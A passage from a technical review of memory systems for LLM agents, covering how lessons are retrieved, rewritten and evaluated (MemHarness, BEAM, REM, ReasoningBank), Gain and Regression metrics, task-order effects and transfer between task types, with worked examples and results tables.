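They also fine-tuned the model to write better strategies, which raised the largest gains to 17 and 13 per cent. The training examples came from successful runs in which the strategy changed the action the agent first proposed. A strategy that leaves the action unchanged cannot have improved it, so this filter removes many useless examples. Some remain, because the first proposal might have worked just as well, or the new action might have been a mistake from which the agent recovered.

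*MemHarness*, which rewrote the credit-card lesson for an agent with a cup, trains the model to judge whether a lesson fits. It stores each lesson with the observation it came from. The model compares that observation with the current situation, then rewrites the lesson or rejects it. If the model rejects the lesson, the software prompts the agent to rely on its own reasoning.

No one supplies correct rewrites for this training. The model learns by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts each task several times and receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for following the required format. The training then compares each attempt with the others:

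```
A = (reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the group
```

The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt, including the rewrites, more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A poor rewrite in a successful attempt therefore still gets credit, a problem that also affects lessons written from a single outcome. Part of the format bonus rewards retrieving between one and five times per attempt. The bonus is tiny, but when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, their rewards differ only in format, and dividing by the spread magnifies those differences.

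Without training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.5 per cent on ALFWorld and 7.8 per cent on WebShop. MemHarness raised these scores to 85.2 and 75.6, but the same training without memory reached 76.4 and 66.1, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The ALFWorld figure is an average over six types of chore. Nearly half of the gain over training without memory came from one type, placing two objects, where success rose from 64.7 to 90.0 per cent. On simple placing and on cooling, MemHarness did slightly worse than training without memory.

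Adding memory without the rewriting step could be harmful. Two existing memory systems, Mem0 and SimpleMem, scored only 52.0 and 54.5 per cent on ALFWorld when combined with the same kind of training. The MemHarness paper attributes the difference to lessons being inserted word for word in situations they did not fit. MemHarness avoids this, but it requires access to the model's weights.

### Learning which lessons help

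Another approach leaves the lessons unchanged and uses past results to learn which ones to retrieve. The simplest version keeps a success rate for each lesson. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, object that a lesson can work on one kind of task and fail on another. Their example is a recursive search strategy that works on small programming problems but runs out of memory on large ones. They also point out that a success rate doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, so one success in one trial looks better than 97 in 100.

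Their system, BEAM, has a separate value model that reads the new task and a candidate lesson, then estimates the probability that the lesson will help. The model outputs two numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the plausible values of that probability. Roughly, α represents evidence that the lesson helps and β represents evidence that it does not. The average estimate is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows as the two numbers grow.

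If α and β were simple counts of successes and failures, each starting from 1, one success in one trial would give an average of 2/3 with a wide range. A record of 97 successes in 100 trials would give 98/102, or 0.96, with a narrow range. BEAM draws a random value from each lesson's range and retrieves the lessons with the highest draws, which is called Thompson sampling. In this example, the lesson with one trial would draw the higher value about one time in thirteen, so the system would occasionally try it and learn more about it. BEAM actually uses a trained network to produce α and β, so the reliability of the ranges depends on how well that network was trained.

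The training signal comes from success or failure on the task. Because the agent receives several lessons at once, Xu and colleagues repeat the attempt with each lesson left out in turn. A lesson's contribution is the result with all the lessons minus the result without that one, which is 1, 0 or −1. They combine this contribution with the agent's performance whenever the lesson was present to get a target between 0 and 1, then train the value model to predict that target.

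Suppose the agent succeeds when given both the plain-mug lesson and the clean-plate lesson. It also succeeds without the mug lesson but fails without the plate lesson. The targets are then 1 for the plate lesson and 0.5 for the mug lesson, even though the mug lesson is more similar to the task. Similarity search would still rank the mug lesson higher next time, but the value model can learn that a task containing "clean" needs a lesson with a cleaning step.

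With five lessons, the method needs five extra attempts for each training example, and the environment must allow the agent to start again. Models also act partly at random, so an attempt may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing lesson. Xu and colleagues report consistent gains over other memory systems on reasoning and coding benchmarks, where a program can check each answer and repeating an attempt is easy.

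### When the agent receives the right record

All of these methods assume that choosing better lessons will improve results. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the agent the record that the benchmark marks as related to each bug. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, it fixed 23 of the 99 bugs without memory, 23 with a summary of the correct record and 24 with the full record. In an earlier study with the same benchmark, correct summaries had raised the success rate from 26.3 to 34.3 per cent, but Chen and colleagues' agent showed no such gain.

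With the full records, the agent took 50 turns on average instead of 70, but the cost of its tokens rose by 70 per cent because the records were so long. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent gave up some of its own exploration to read the record, without fixing more bugs.

The researchers estimated how much of a record the agent took up by checking which of the record's file paths, function names and class names later appeared in the agent's own text and commands. They left out names that the agent had also come across without memory. The agent referred to 27 per cent of the names in a full record, 46 per cent of those in a correct summary and 3 per cent of those in a summary of an unrelated bug. The full record still led to the most references per run, about 18 compared with 4 for the correct summary. The agent's file reader returned only about half of each full record,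 which may partly explain the lower percentage. A matching name shows that the agent mentioned something, but does not show that it helped.

Chen and colleagues' system, REM, reduces each record to a document of about 270 tokens that covers where the bug was, what caused it, how the earlier agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. An agent given this document referred to 69 per cent of the names in it. With the document, the agent fixed 26.9 per cent of the bugs over three rounds, compared with 24.9 per cent without memory.

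The full version of REM also shows the agent the earlier code changes if one of its tests fails, then removes them after one turn. This raised the result to 27.6 per cent, but the result fell back to 24.9 per cent when the code changes stayed in the input. None of these differences is statistically significant, though REM did better than no memory in all three rounds and cost 17 per cent less.

The effect also varied with the agent's strength. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with five Claude models, once each. The table gives the number of bugs fixed out of 99.

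| Agent | No memory | Retrieved document | Correct document supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

The three weaker agents improved slightly and the two stronger ones got worse. Supplying the correct document did not reverse the pattern, so poor retrieval cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong agent would have found the bug anyway and that the document displaces the agent's own reasoning. Most of the differences are small, however, and the last column counts two bugs with no correct document as failures. Sonnet 4.5 without memory fixed between 23 and 26 bugs in repeated rounds. Only the drop of eight for Opus 4.8 is clearly larger than that variation, and it comes from a single round.

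### When the lesson is replaced with nonsense

Counting references cannot show whether an agent's success depends on a lesson's content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of ExpeL, tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by damaging the retrieved text. They shuffled the steps of raw records, emptied the records, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons, emptied them, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant sentences such as "Literature contains various genres and styles". The experiments covered four memory systems, 13 models and nine test environments.

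ExpeL gives the agent both raw records and lessons. With GPT-4o as the agent, emptying the records or replacing them with irrelevant ones sharply lowered success on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. Changing the records also had a larger effect than changing the lessons in Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

The agent might have neglected the lessons because it could rely on the records. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested ReasoningBank, which gives the agent only lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of tasks. But irrelevant sentences, or even strings of symbols, worked about as well as the real lessons and occasionally better. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of ReasoningBank's advantage over an agent without memory may come from the mere presence or style of a block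 of advice rather than the content of the lessons.

Shen and colleagues' results on mathematics problems suggest a similar but weaker effect. They measured how much lessons reduced the model's uncertainty about its output. Randomly chosen lessons reduced it more than half as much as retrieved ones did (97 against 172 on their scale), though the retrieved lessons had the larger effect on 76 per cent of problems. Lower uncertainty tends to go with shorter reasoning, but the answer may still be wrong.

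Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents neglect lessons. Many lessons are too vague to guide an action. Models also give more weight to recent events in the current task. In an analysis of how different parts of the input affected Qwen3-32B's output, the lessons had little influence. Finally, some tasks need no memory. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several articles, Qwen3-32B got 62 right with ExpeL's memory intact and between 63 and 65 with it damaged.

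Lessons may help an agent with some tasks and cause failures on others, so an unchanged success rate does not prove that the agent ignored them. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that agents solved without lessons and failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, distraction from the user's request accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of these failures, depending on the site. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent more often followed a pattern that did not match the page, or drew a conclusion without checking it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge 355 failures on tasks that an agent had reliably solved without memory. The model attributed 52 per cent of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed.

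## Measuring whether the memory helps

Lee and colleagues compare an agent's outcome on each task with a no-memory baseline and report two rates, to separate the tasks that the memory helps with from those it makes the agent fail.

### Gain and Regression

Gain is the share of tasks failed without memory that the agent solves with it. Regression is the share of tasks solved without memory that the agent fails with it:

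```
Gain       = Pr( M = 1 | B = 0 )
Regression = Pr( M = 0 | B = 1 )
```

B is the outcome of a task without memory and M is the outcome with memory, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. The vertical bar means "given that", so the denominator of each rate is the number of tasks that meet the condition after the bar.

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. With a Gain of 40 per cent, it solves 8 of the 20 tasks it used to fail. With a Regression of 10 per cent, it fails 8 of the 80 tasks it used to solve.

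| | Solved with memory | Failed with memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without memory | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Failed without memory | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The average is still 80 per cent, although 16 outcomes have changed.

The two rates determine the change in the average:

```
change in success rate = (1 − b) × Gain − b × Regression
```

Here b is the success rate without memory. To keep the average success rate unchanged, Gain must be four times Regression if b is 0.8, and nineteen times if b is 0.95. The same Gain and Regression can therefore raise a weak agent's average and lower a strong one's.

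In Lee and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 225 of 235 games without memory. With an adapted version of ReasoningBank, it had a Gain of 47 per cent and a Regression of only 5 per cent, but in an average run it gained about 5 games and lost about 12. The Gain figure is also imprecise because it is based on the ten games the agent failed without memory, so one game changes it by ten percentage points.

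### Rerunning without memory

Some outcomes change between runs even without memory, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose that the agent always solves 70 of the 100 tasks, never solves 10, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. It then solves about 80 tasks in each run. In a second run, it solves about five of the 20 tasks that it failed in the first, and fails about five of the 80 that it solved. This gives a Gain of about 25 per cent and a Regression of about 6 per cent, although neither run used memory.

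If an agent like this had the Gain of 40 per cent and Regression of 10 per cent from the earlier example, chance would explain about ten of the 16 changed outcomes. The memory would be responsible for about three extra successes and three extra failures. Only the Gain and Regression above the level of a rerun can be attributed to the memory.

To measure that level, Lee and colleagues ran the agent without memory three times and took the majority outcome for each task as B. They then ran it without memory three more times and scored these runs as if they came from a memory system. Averaged over eight sets of tasks, the reruns had a Regression of 9.7 per cent. Without this control, a memory system with a Regression of 9 per cent would look harmful, although it breaks no more tasks than rerunning the agent without memory does. A memory can also make an agent more consistent. Lee and colleagues'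 own system, WikiTrace, had a Regression of 4.5 per cent, below the rerun level.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026, not the group that developed BEAM) reports a larger experiment in which memory had almost no effect on which issues the agent solved beyond chance variation. The experiment tested three memory systems, one of them in two configurations, on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified, using an agent based on GPT-6 Luna. Each configuration and the baseline without memory were run four times. On average, a run with memory solved between 17.3 and 20.4 issues that a run without memory failed, and failed between 15.3 and 21.4 that the other run solved. Two runs without memory differed by 18.1 issues in each direction. Average success rates were between 72.7 and 73.4 per cent with memory and 73.0 per cent without it, while memory raised the cost per issue by between 9 and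 293 per cent.

A rerun shows how many failures to expect by chance, but not which failures the memory caused. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, looks only at 76 tasks that the agent solved in all three runs without memory. It attributes a failure to the memory only if a stored item visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. The paper reports 115 such cases, found by reading failed runs from five memory systems.

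This second condition is necessary because a perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence that an agent will always solve a task. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on a task will solve it four times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Xu and colleagues found 87 runs with memory that failed on issues the agent had solved in all four runs without it. A language model reviewed the 87 runs and identified a harmful use of memory in only one, while in 80 it found that the agent had not acted on any stored item. However, the review looked for specific actions traceable to a specific item, so it could have missed a more general effect, such as distraction by a longer input.

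### Other controls

Five further controls test other explanations for an apparent benefit.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Several complete runs, each with a new memory | One run was lucky |
| Shuffled task order | The memory helps only if tasks arrive in a convenient order |
| Unprocessed trajectories in place of lessons | Past records help, but turning them into lessons adds nothing |
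| Held-out tasks with the memory frozen | The agent learned during the test and not from the earlier tasks |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Any block of advice would have had the same effect |

A single run can be misleading. Two runs of Xu and colleagues' baseline, for example, had different outcomes on about 36 of the 500 issues. If each of these differences is equally likely to favor either run, the two runs' scores will usually differ by up to 12 issues, or 2.4 percentage points. The uncertainty can be greater for a memory that grows during the run, because one early lesson may affect many later tasks.

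Each repeated run also has to start with an empty memory. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), Son, Han and colleagues tested a question-answering system that stores its reasoning and recalls it for similar questions. When they repeated a test without clearing the store, all 100 questions already had a record from an earlier run, so the system could look up its previous answers. After they corrected this, the score on one set of questions fell from 29.5 to 22.8 per cent.

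*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least three versions of an agent, one with the proposed memory, one with no written memory and one with raw trajectories. Including raw trajectories separates the claim that past experience helps from the claim that a written lesson is a good way to store it. If the agent with raw trajectories succeeds as often as the one with the proposed memory, turning them into lessons has not improved the success rate, though it may still save tokens.

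Freezing the memory is the clearest way to test what the agent learned beforehand. In one experiment, *Use and Disuse* (2026) restores the same copy of the memory before every test task, so the agent can change its notes during a task but cannot carry the changes to the next. In another of the paper's experiments, two agents add lessons as they work through the ScienceWorld tasks, one starting with lessons from ALFWorld and the other with none. The difference in their results depends partly on what each agent learned from ScienceWorld, so it does not measure the value of the ALFWorld lessons alone.

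*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent keeps improving as it works by comparing an agent that keeps its accumulated experience with one that has lost it, on a matched task. Testing an agent with a frozen memory cannot measure this continued improvement.

The last control in the table addresses results like those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that irrelevant sentences worked about as well as ReasoningBank's lessons. *AhaBench* (2026) compares every extracted rule with irrelevant text and with shuffled text of the same length.

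All of these comparisons assume that the agents differ only in their memory. Son and colleagues at first measured a gain of 37 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, but they had corrected the code that reads the chosen letter from the model's answer only in the version with memory. With the same code in both versions, the gain was one point. In earlier tests, their system wrote records but never read them, so neither version used memory. *MemDelta* (2026) attributes an 11-point gain for a conversational memory to a better embedding model.

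After these corrections, Son and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 points over eight sets of questions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.1 to 4.6. They do not conclude that memory is useless, because the questions were unrelated to one another and, for 76 per cent of them, the store held nothing similar enough to recall.

### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both produced clear gains on WebArena in their developers' tests. Studies of such web agents usually report one run in a fixed task order. Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) retested both methods in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using three runs per setting and shuffled task orders.

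Ye and colleagues used three benchmarks: the 812 tasks of WebArena, the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which also require the agent to interpret images, and 267 tasks from SCUBA, which cover work in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini both performed the tasks and wrote the lessons. It was given the benchmark's own label for each run rather than another model's judgement, so a judge's errors could not explain a poor result.

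The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed in the default order.

| | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | 54.9 | 29.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 54.5 | 28.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 55.6 | 31.1 |

Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse than no memory on all three benchmarks, and ReasoningBank did slightly better. On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, or about 12 tasks, with a p-value of 0.23. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 23 per cent of such experiments. With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect may be real, but it is much smaller than the gains of about five to eight points that Ouyang and colleagues reported. On SCUBA, an agent given unprocessed trajectories scored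 33.2 per cent, higher than with either kind of lesson.

The gain was probably smaller partly because the model was stronger to begin with. Without memory, GPT-5-mini completed 55.3 per cent of the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed 53.9 per cent with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues conclude that the methods work for less capable web agents and that stronger agents need better memories.

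Results also varied more between runs when memory was used. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation over three runs with and without memory, for two methods on 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of those. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 8 tasks without memory and by 14 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues attribute the greater variation to chance successes early in a run, which produce lessons that affect later tasks.

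A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the pattern does not hold in every experiment. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate varied less with memory (a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points over four runs) than without it (1.5 points).

### The effect of task order

These benchmarks present tasks in numerical order by default. Ye and colleagues plotted the agent's success rate without memory across this order. In two of the three sequences they show, the rate began at around 75 per cent and dropped below 40 per cent after task 150. The task writers may have started with easy ones. For a memory system, however, this order works as a curriculum, because the agent stores lessons from tasks it can do before it reaches the hard ones.

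Ye and colleagues then put the tasks in two random orders, with three runs for each.

| | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WebArena** (no memory: 54.8) | | | |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| **VisualWebArena** (no memory: 54.9) | | | |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

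When the WebArena tasks were shuffled, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both fell well below the agent without memory. ReasoningBank lost 5 points, or about 41 tasks, in the first shuffled order. On VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory lost about two points, while ReasoningBank did at least as well as in the default order. Task order can therefore turn a small gain into a substantial loss, though it did not always do so.

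Ye and colleagues compare all three task orders with a single no-memory score, since an agent without memory does each task independently. This is reasonable as long as earlier tasks don't change the websites in ways that make later tasks harder.

### Lessons that ignore the agent's limits

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's lessons to find out what had gone wrong. Many recommended using an API, which lets a program request data from a website directly. The advice was sensible in general but useless to this agent, which could only operate a browser. ReasoningBank's prompt for writing lessons did not mention that restriction, so the model kept recommending APIs and the agent kept retrieving the advice.

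Other lessons told the agent to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out. Ye and colleagues call this problem underspecification, meaning that the model that writes the lesson lacks information about what the agent can do or what the task requires.

Ambiguous tasks caused similar trouble. In one WebArena task, the user mentions jaw bruxism, or teeth grinding, and asks the agent to show something that could help. To pass, the agent must find a mouth guard in the online shop. The agent gave medical advice without opening a page, and failed. The resulting lesson was to gather details about the patient before giving medical guidance, which would not help the agent find the product.

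A faulty label can also mislead the model. An agent was asked how much a user had spent on a certain day and correctly answered "$0.00", but the benchmark's checker accepted only "0" and marked the run as a failure. The model then looked for a mistake that did not exist and wrote a lesson about checking the user's other accounts.

A model can also learn the wrong method from a successful run. One task was to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The map website did not produce a route, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The result was about 22 kilometres. The agent added 30 per cent for bends in the road, estimated the driving time and answered yes. The benchmark required only the word "yes", so the run counted as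 a success, and the model stored the calculation as a reliable fallback.

The agent then used this estimate in later map tasks instead of the website's route planner. Chance determined whether the lesson appeared in a run, and the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it. This may be one way memory increases the variation between runs.

### How much better information helped

Ye and colleagues tried to correct the problem by giving the lesson-writing model the benchmark's scoring criteria, the result for each criterion, and a record of which clicks and text entries had failed. They also revised the model's prompt to ask for knowledge about navigating the site and to prohibit advice about APIs, outside websites or user confirmation. The acting agent did not see the scoring criteria.

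In the first shuffled order, all three together raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent. They added 1.1 points in the second and left the score about the same in the default order. Both shuffled scores remained below the 54.8 per cent that the agent scored without memory.

Ye and colleagues state that the changes recovered 31 per cent of the loss, but they don't show the calculation. Their published averages imply about 44 per cent overall (2.9 of 5.0 points in one order and 1.1 of 4.1 in the other). On either figure, more than half of the loss remains unexplained.

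Even this partial recovery may be larger than it would be in real use. The researchers revised the prompt after reading lessons from the same benchmarks, so it prohibits the mistakes they had found there. The scoring criteria can also include correct answers, which an agent working for a real user would not normally have.

### Other models and the study's limits

Ye and colleagues repeated the WebArena test with two other models, again with three runs per setting.

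| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank, default order | ReasoningBank, first shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse with the shuffled order than with no memory, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point. The small gains are harder to attribute to a strong baseline in light of GPT-OSS-120B's results, because it started much lower than GPT-5-mini and still gained nothing in the default order. The evidence that memory increases variation was weaker for these models. The standard deviation rose in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce.

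In a third kind of memory, a separate agent reviews each run and can edit a set of files, including the main agent's instructions. With this memory, the success rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks such as managing calendars and email, fell from 24.5 to 22.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5 to 29.7 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

The main experiments cover only two methods, one model and web browsing, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the newest memory systems. They read only a subset of the lessons, so they may have missed other kinds of error. They suspect that the unexplained part of the loss comes from some combination of the tasks, the memory design and the model, but their experiments do not separate the three.

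## Do lessons carry over to different tasks?

An agent that has learned from one kind of task will often go on to another. Its memory bank then holds both old and new lessons, but the model's input has room for only a few. The old lessons may help with the new tasks or take the place of more useful ones, and the new lessons can have the same effects when the agent returns to the old tasks.

### Forward and backward transfer

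Researchers measure these effects with two quantities from continual learning, the study of systems that learn several tasks in sequence. Suppose an agent builds memory on tasks of kind A and then on tasks of kind B:

```
forward transfer  = S_B(A, then B) − S_B(B only)
backward transfer = S_A(A, then B) − S_A(A only)
```

S_A and S_B are the success rates on test tasks of each kind, and the brackets show which tasks the agent built its memory on. If an agent with memory from B alone solves 60 per cent of B tasks, and an agent that started with A before B solves 65 per cent, forward transfer is +5 points. A value below zero is negative transfer. Negative backward transfer is usually called forgetting, although the old lessons are still in the memory bank.

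Both formulas compare two agents with memory and omit the no-memory baseline, so an agent can show positive transfer and still do worse than it would without memory.

### Placing chores before cleaning chores

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of transfer in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, using a pair of related tasks in each of two simulators. In ALFWorld, the easier chore was to put an object somewhere, and the harder one was to put a clean object somewhere. Without memory, the model Qwen-Plus solved 95 per cent of the easier chores and 54 per cent of the harder ones. In BabyAI, an agent moves through rooms on a grid. The easier tasks were a mixture of going to things, picking them up and opening doors, and the harder task was to find a named object. Without memory, Qwen-Plus solved 70 per cent of the easier tasks and 49 per cent of the harder ones.

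The agent worked through 200 training tasks of one kind and then 200 of the other, adding an entry to its memory after every attempt, successful or not. In one version, the entry was the raw trajectory; in the other, it was a set of about three lessons drawn from the trajectory, which Hu and colleagues call insights. For each new task, the software retrieved the one entry that matched it best by keywords. The table shows the percentage of 100 separate test tasks that the agent solved when the easier kind came first, averaged over two runs.

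| Harder task | Stored form | Memory from the harder task only | Memory from the easier task, then the harder | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld cleaning | Raw trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld cleaning | Insights | 65.5 | 72.0 | +6.5 |
| BabyAI search | Raw trajectories | 53.5 | 46.0 | −7.5 |
| BabyAI search | Insights | 46.0 | 55.0 | +9.0 |

Earlier experience lowered success when the agent stored raw trajectories and raised it when the agent stored insights. Each score is based on 200 attempts, so each transfer figure has a standard error of four to five points if the attempts are independent. The individual figures are therefore imprecise, but the contrast appeared in both simulators.

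One ALFWorld test shows how a raw record can mislead. The agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and it retrieved the record of a chore that involved placing a bowl but not cleaning it. It reasoned that its own bowl was probably clean because it had been on a dining table, a clean surface. It put the bowl in the fridge unwashed and failed. An agent with no placing experience and an agent with insights both washed the bowl first.

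Insights can leave out the same step. Hu and colleagues reproduce one from a chore with a bowl that says to go directly to the destination after picking up the object, which is bad advice when the bowl is dirty. They argue that abstract guidance is less likely than a full script to replace the agent's own reasoning, so the agent may still notice the word "clean" in the task.

In another example, an agent with raw records took a hand towel to the sink and searched for soap but never used the cleaning command. An agent with insights retrieved the advice that this command works only at a cleaning station, and succeeded. That advice presumably came from earlier cleaning chores, since placing chores involve no cleaning. The example therefore shows the value of stating a condition clearly more than transfer between the two kinds of chore.

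### Where the loss occurred

Hu and colleagues split the ALFWorld cleaning tests into the 54 tasks that the agent solved without memory and the 46 that it failed. With raw records, earlier placing experience raised success on the easy tasks by 4.6 points and lowered it on the hard ones by 26.1. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives the overall loss:

```
0.54 × 4.6 − 0.46 × 26.1 = 2.5 − 12.0 = −9.5
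```

On the memory measures, Regression fell by 4.6 points and Gain by 26.1. Hu and colleagues point out that the agent can solve the easy tasks whatever it retrieves but depends on the guidance for the hard ones. On BabyAI too, most of the loss with raw records was on the hard tasks, where success fell by 12.7 points, compared with 2.0 on the easy ones.

The agent could also lose the most on the hard tasks, which it had failed without memory. With cleaning records alone it solved 80.5 of the 100 tasks, so it must have solved at least 26 of the hard ones. After it also learned from placing chores, it solved 71, including at least 17 of the hard ones. Adding the placing records reduced the benefit of memory on the hard tasks, but the agent still did better than with no memory.

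### Final success rates

With both kinds of experience, the two agents finished almost level on the cleaning chores, at 71.0 per cent with raw records and 72.0 with insights, both well above the no-memory baseline of 54. The transfer figures of −9.5 for raw records and +6.5 for insights make insights look far better because the agent with raw records started from a higher level, 80.5 per cent compared with 65.5. For an agent that only ever cleans, raw records were better by 15 points.

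On BabyAI, the choice between raw records and insights affected the final result. The agent with raw records ended at 46 per cent, three points below its no-memory baseline, while the agent with insights ended at 55 per cent, six points above it. With insights from search tasks alone, however, the agent had scored only 46 per cent, and it beat its baseline only when it also had lessons from the mixed tasks.

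When the harder kind of task came first, the two forms of memory transferred about equally well. Forward transfer to BabyAI's mixed tasks was +7.0 points with raw records and +7.5 with insights. On ALFWorld's placing chores it was −0.5 and −2.5 respectively, but a baseline of 95 per cent left little room to improve. A procedure for the harder chore can still work on the easier one, since an agent that washes a mug unnecessarily will also put it in the cabinet.

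Learning the easier tasks second caused some forgetting of the harder ones. Backward transfer, the change in score on the earlier tasks, was −5.5 points with raw records and −3.5 with insights on ALFWorld's cleaning chores. On BabyAI's search tasks it was −4.0 with raw records and about +3.5 with insights. Hu and colleagues conclude that abstraction can reduce forgetting, but insights did not lead to higher final scores. Adding the changes to the starting scores gives 75 per cent on the cleaning chores with raw records and 62 with insights, so the agent that forgot more still did much better. On BabyAI, both agents ended at 49.5.

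### Storing lessons together or separately

In a second study, Hu and colleagues used only insights and compared three ways for the agent to store and retrieve them. The first, used in the experiments above, kept the three or so insights from each attempt in one bundle and retrieved a single bundle at the start of a task. The second stored each insight separately, with a note on when to use it, and retrieved the best three. The third also stored them separately but searched again every four steps. Each search therefore returned about the same amount of advice.

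The table gives the final success rate after both kinds of training, with forward transfer in brackets.

| | ALFWorld cleaning | ALFWorld placing | BabyAI search | BabyAI mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54 | 95 | 49 | 70 |
| Bundled, one search | 72.0 (+6.5) | 94.5 (−2.5) | 55.0 (+9.0) | 73.0 (+7.5) |
| Separate, one search | 53.0 (−2.0) | 97.0 (+0.5) | 47.0 (+15.0) | 74.5 (−1.0) |
| Separate, repeated search | 78.0 (−1.5) | 98.5 (−0.5) | 45.5 (−2.5) | 77.5 (+7.5) |

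No arrangement had the best forward transfer on every task. The largest figure, +15.0, was for an agent that finished below its no-memory baseline. This agent had solved only 32 per cent with separately stored insights from search tasks alone, so it had a lot of room to improve.

That low starting point came from repetitive lessons. Every search task has the form "find the object", and the insights from 200 such tasks mostly repeat the same method of checking rooms. The tasks were so alike that the software retrieved the same insight first for 88.5 per cent of the test tasks, and the 240 items it retrieved included only 13 different ones, although differently worded notes on when to use each insight made the bank look varied. Hu and colleagues call this retrieval diversity collapse. Insights from the mixed tasks were more varied, covering doors, dead ends and lost bearings, and separate storage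 let the software pick the right one for those tasks.

Bundling lessons worked better than storing them separately on the cleaning chores when the agent searched only once. Hu and colleagues suggest that finding, taking, cleaning and placing an object form one routine, which separate storage breaks up. An agent might then retrieve three pieces of advice about finding objects and none about cleaning them.

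Searching again during the task can avoid this problem. In one run, an agent holding an egg retrieved advice it needed at that moment, that it could clean objects only at a sink basin. Repeated searching gave the highest final success on three of the four kinds of task. It did worst on BabyAI's search tasks, where the agent does much the same thing throughout, so searching again turns up little new advice. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search frequency, because agents that retrieve different advice in training also later store different lessons.

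Storing insights separately and retrieving them with one search also caused the most forgetting. After the agent learned the search tasks, its success rate on BabyAI's mixed tasks fell from 75.5 to 65.5 per cent. The older insights were still in the bank, but the search tasks had added many near-identical ones, which the software often retrieved instead. Bundling caused no forgetting here, but that agent's success rate was 65.5 per cent throughout.

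Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of tasks in each simulator, one model and one retrieval method. The tasks in each pair are also closely related and use the same commands.

### Between coding benchmarks

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested transfer between six coding benchmarks, which include programming puzzles, repairs to real software, machine-learning research and the replication of astrophysics papers. An agent tested on one benchmark could retrieve three memories, all from its runs on the other five. GPT-5-mini did the tasks, judged the runs and wrote the memories, which took four forms. The table gives average success across all six benchmarks.

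| Memory | Solved in at least one of three attempts (%) | Average success per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Raw trajectories | 53.4 | 43.8 |
| Workflows | 53.8 | 44.9 |
| Summaries | 54.6 | 45.1 |
| Insights | 56.0 | 45.4 |

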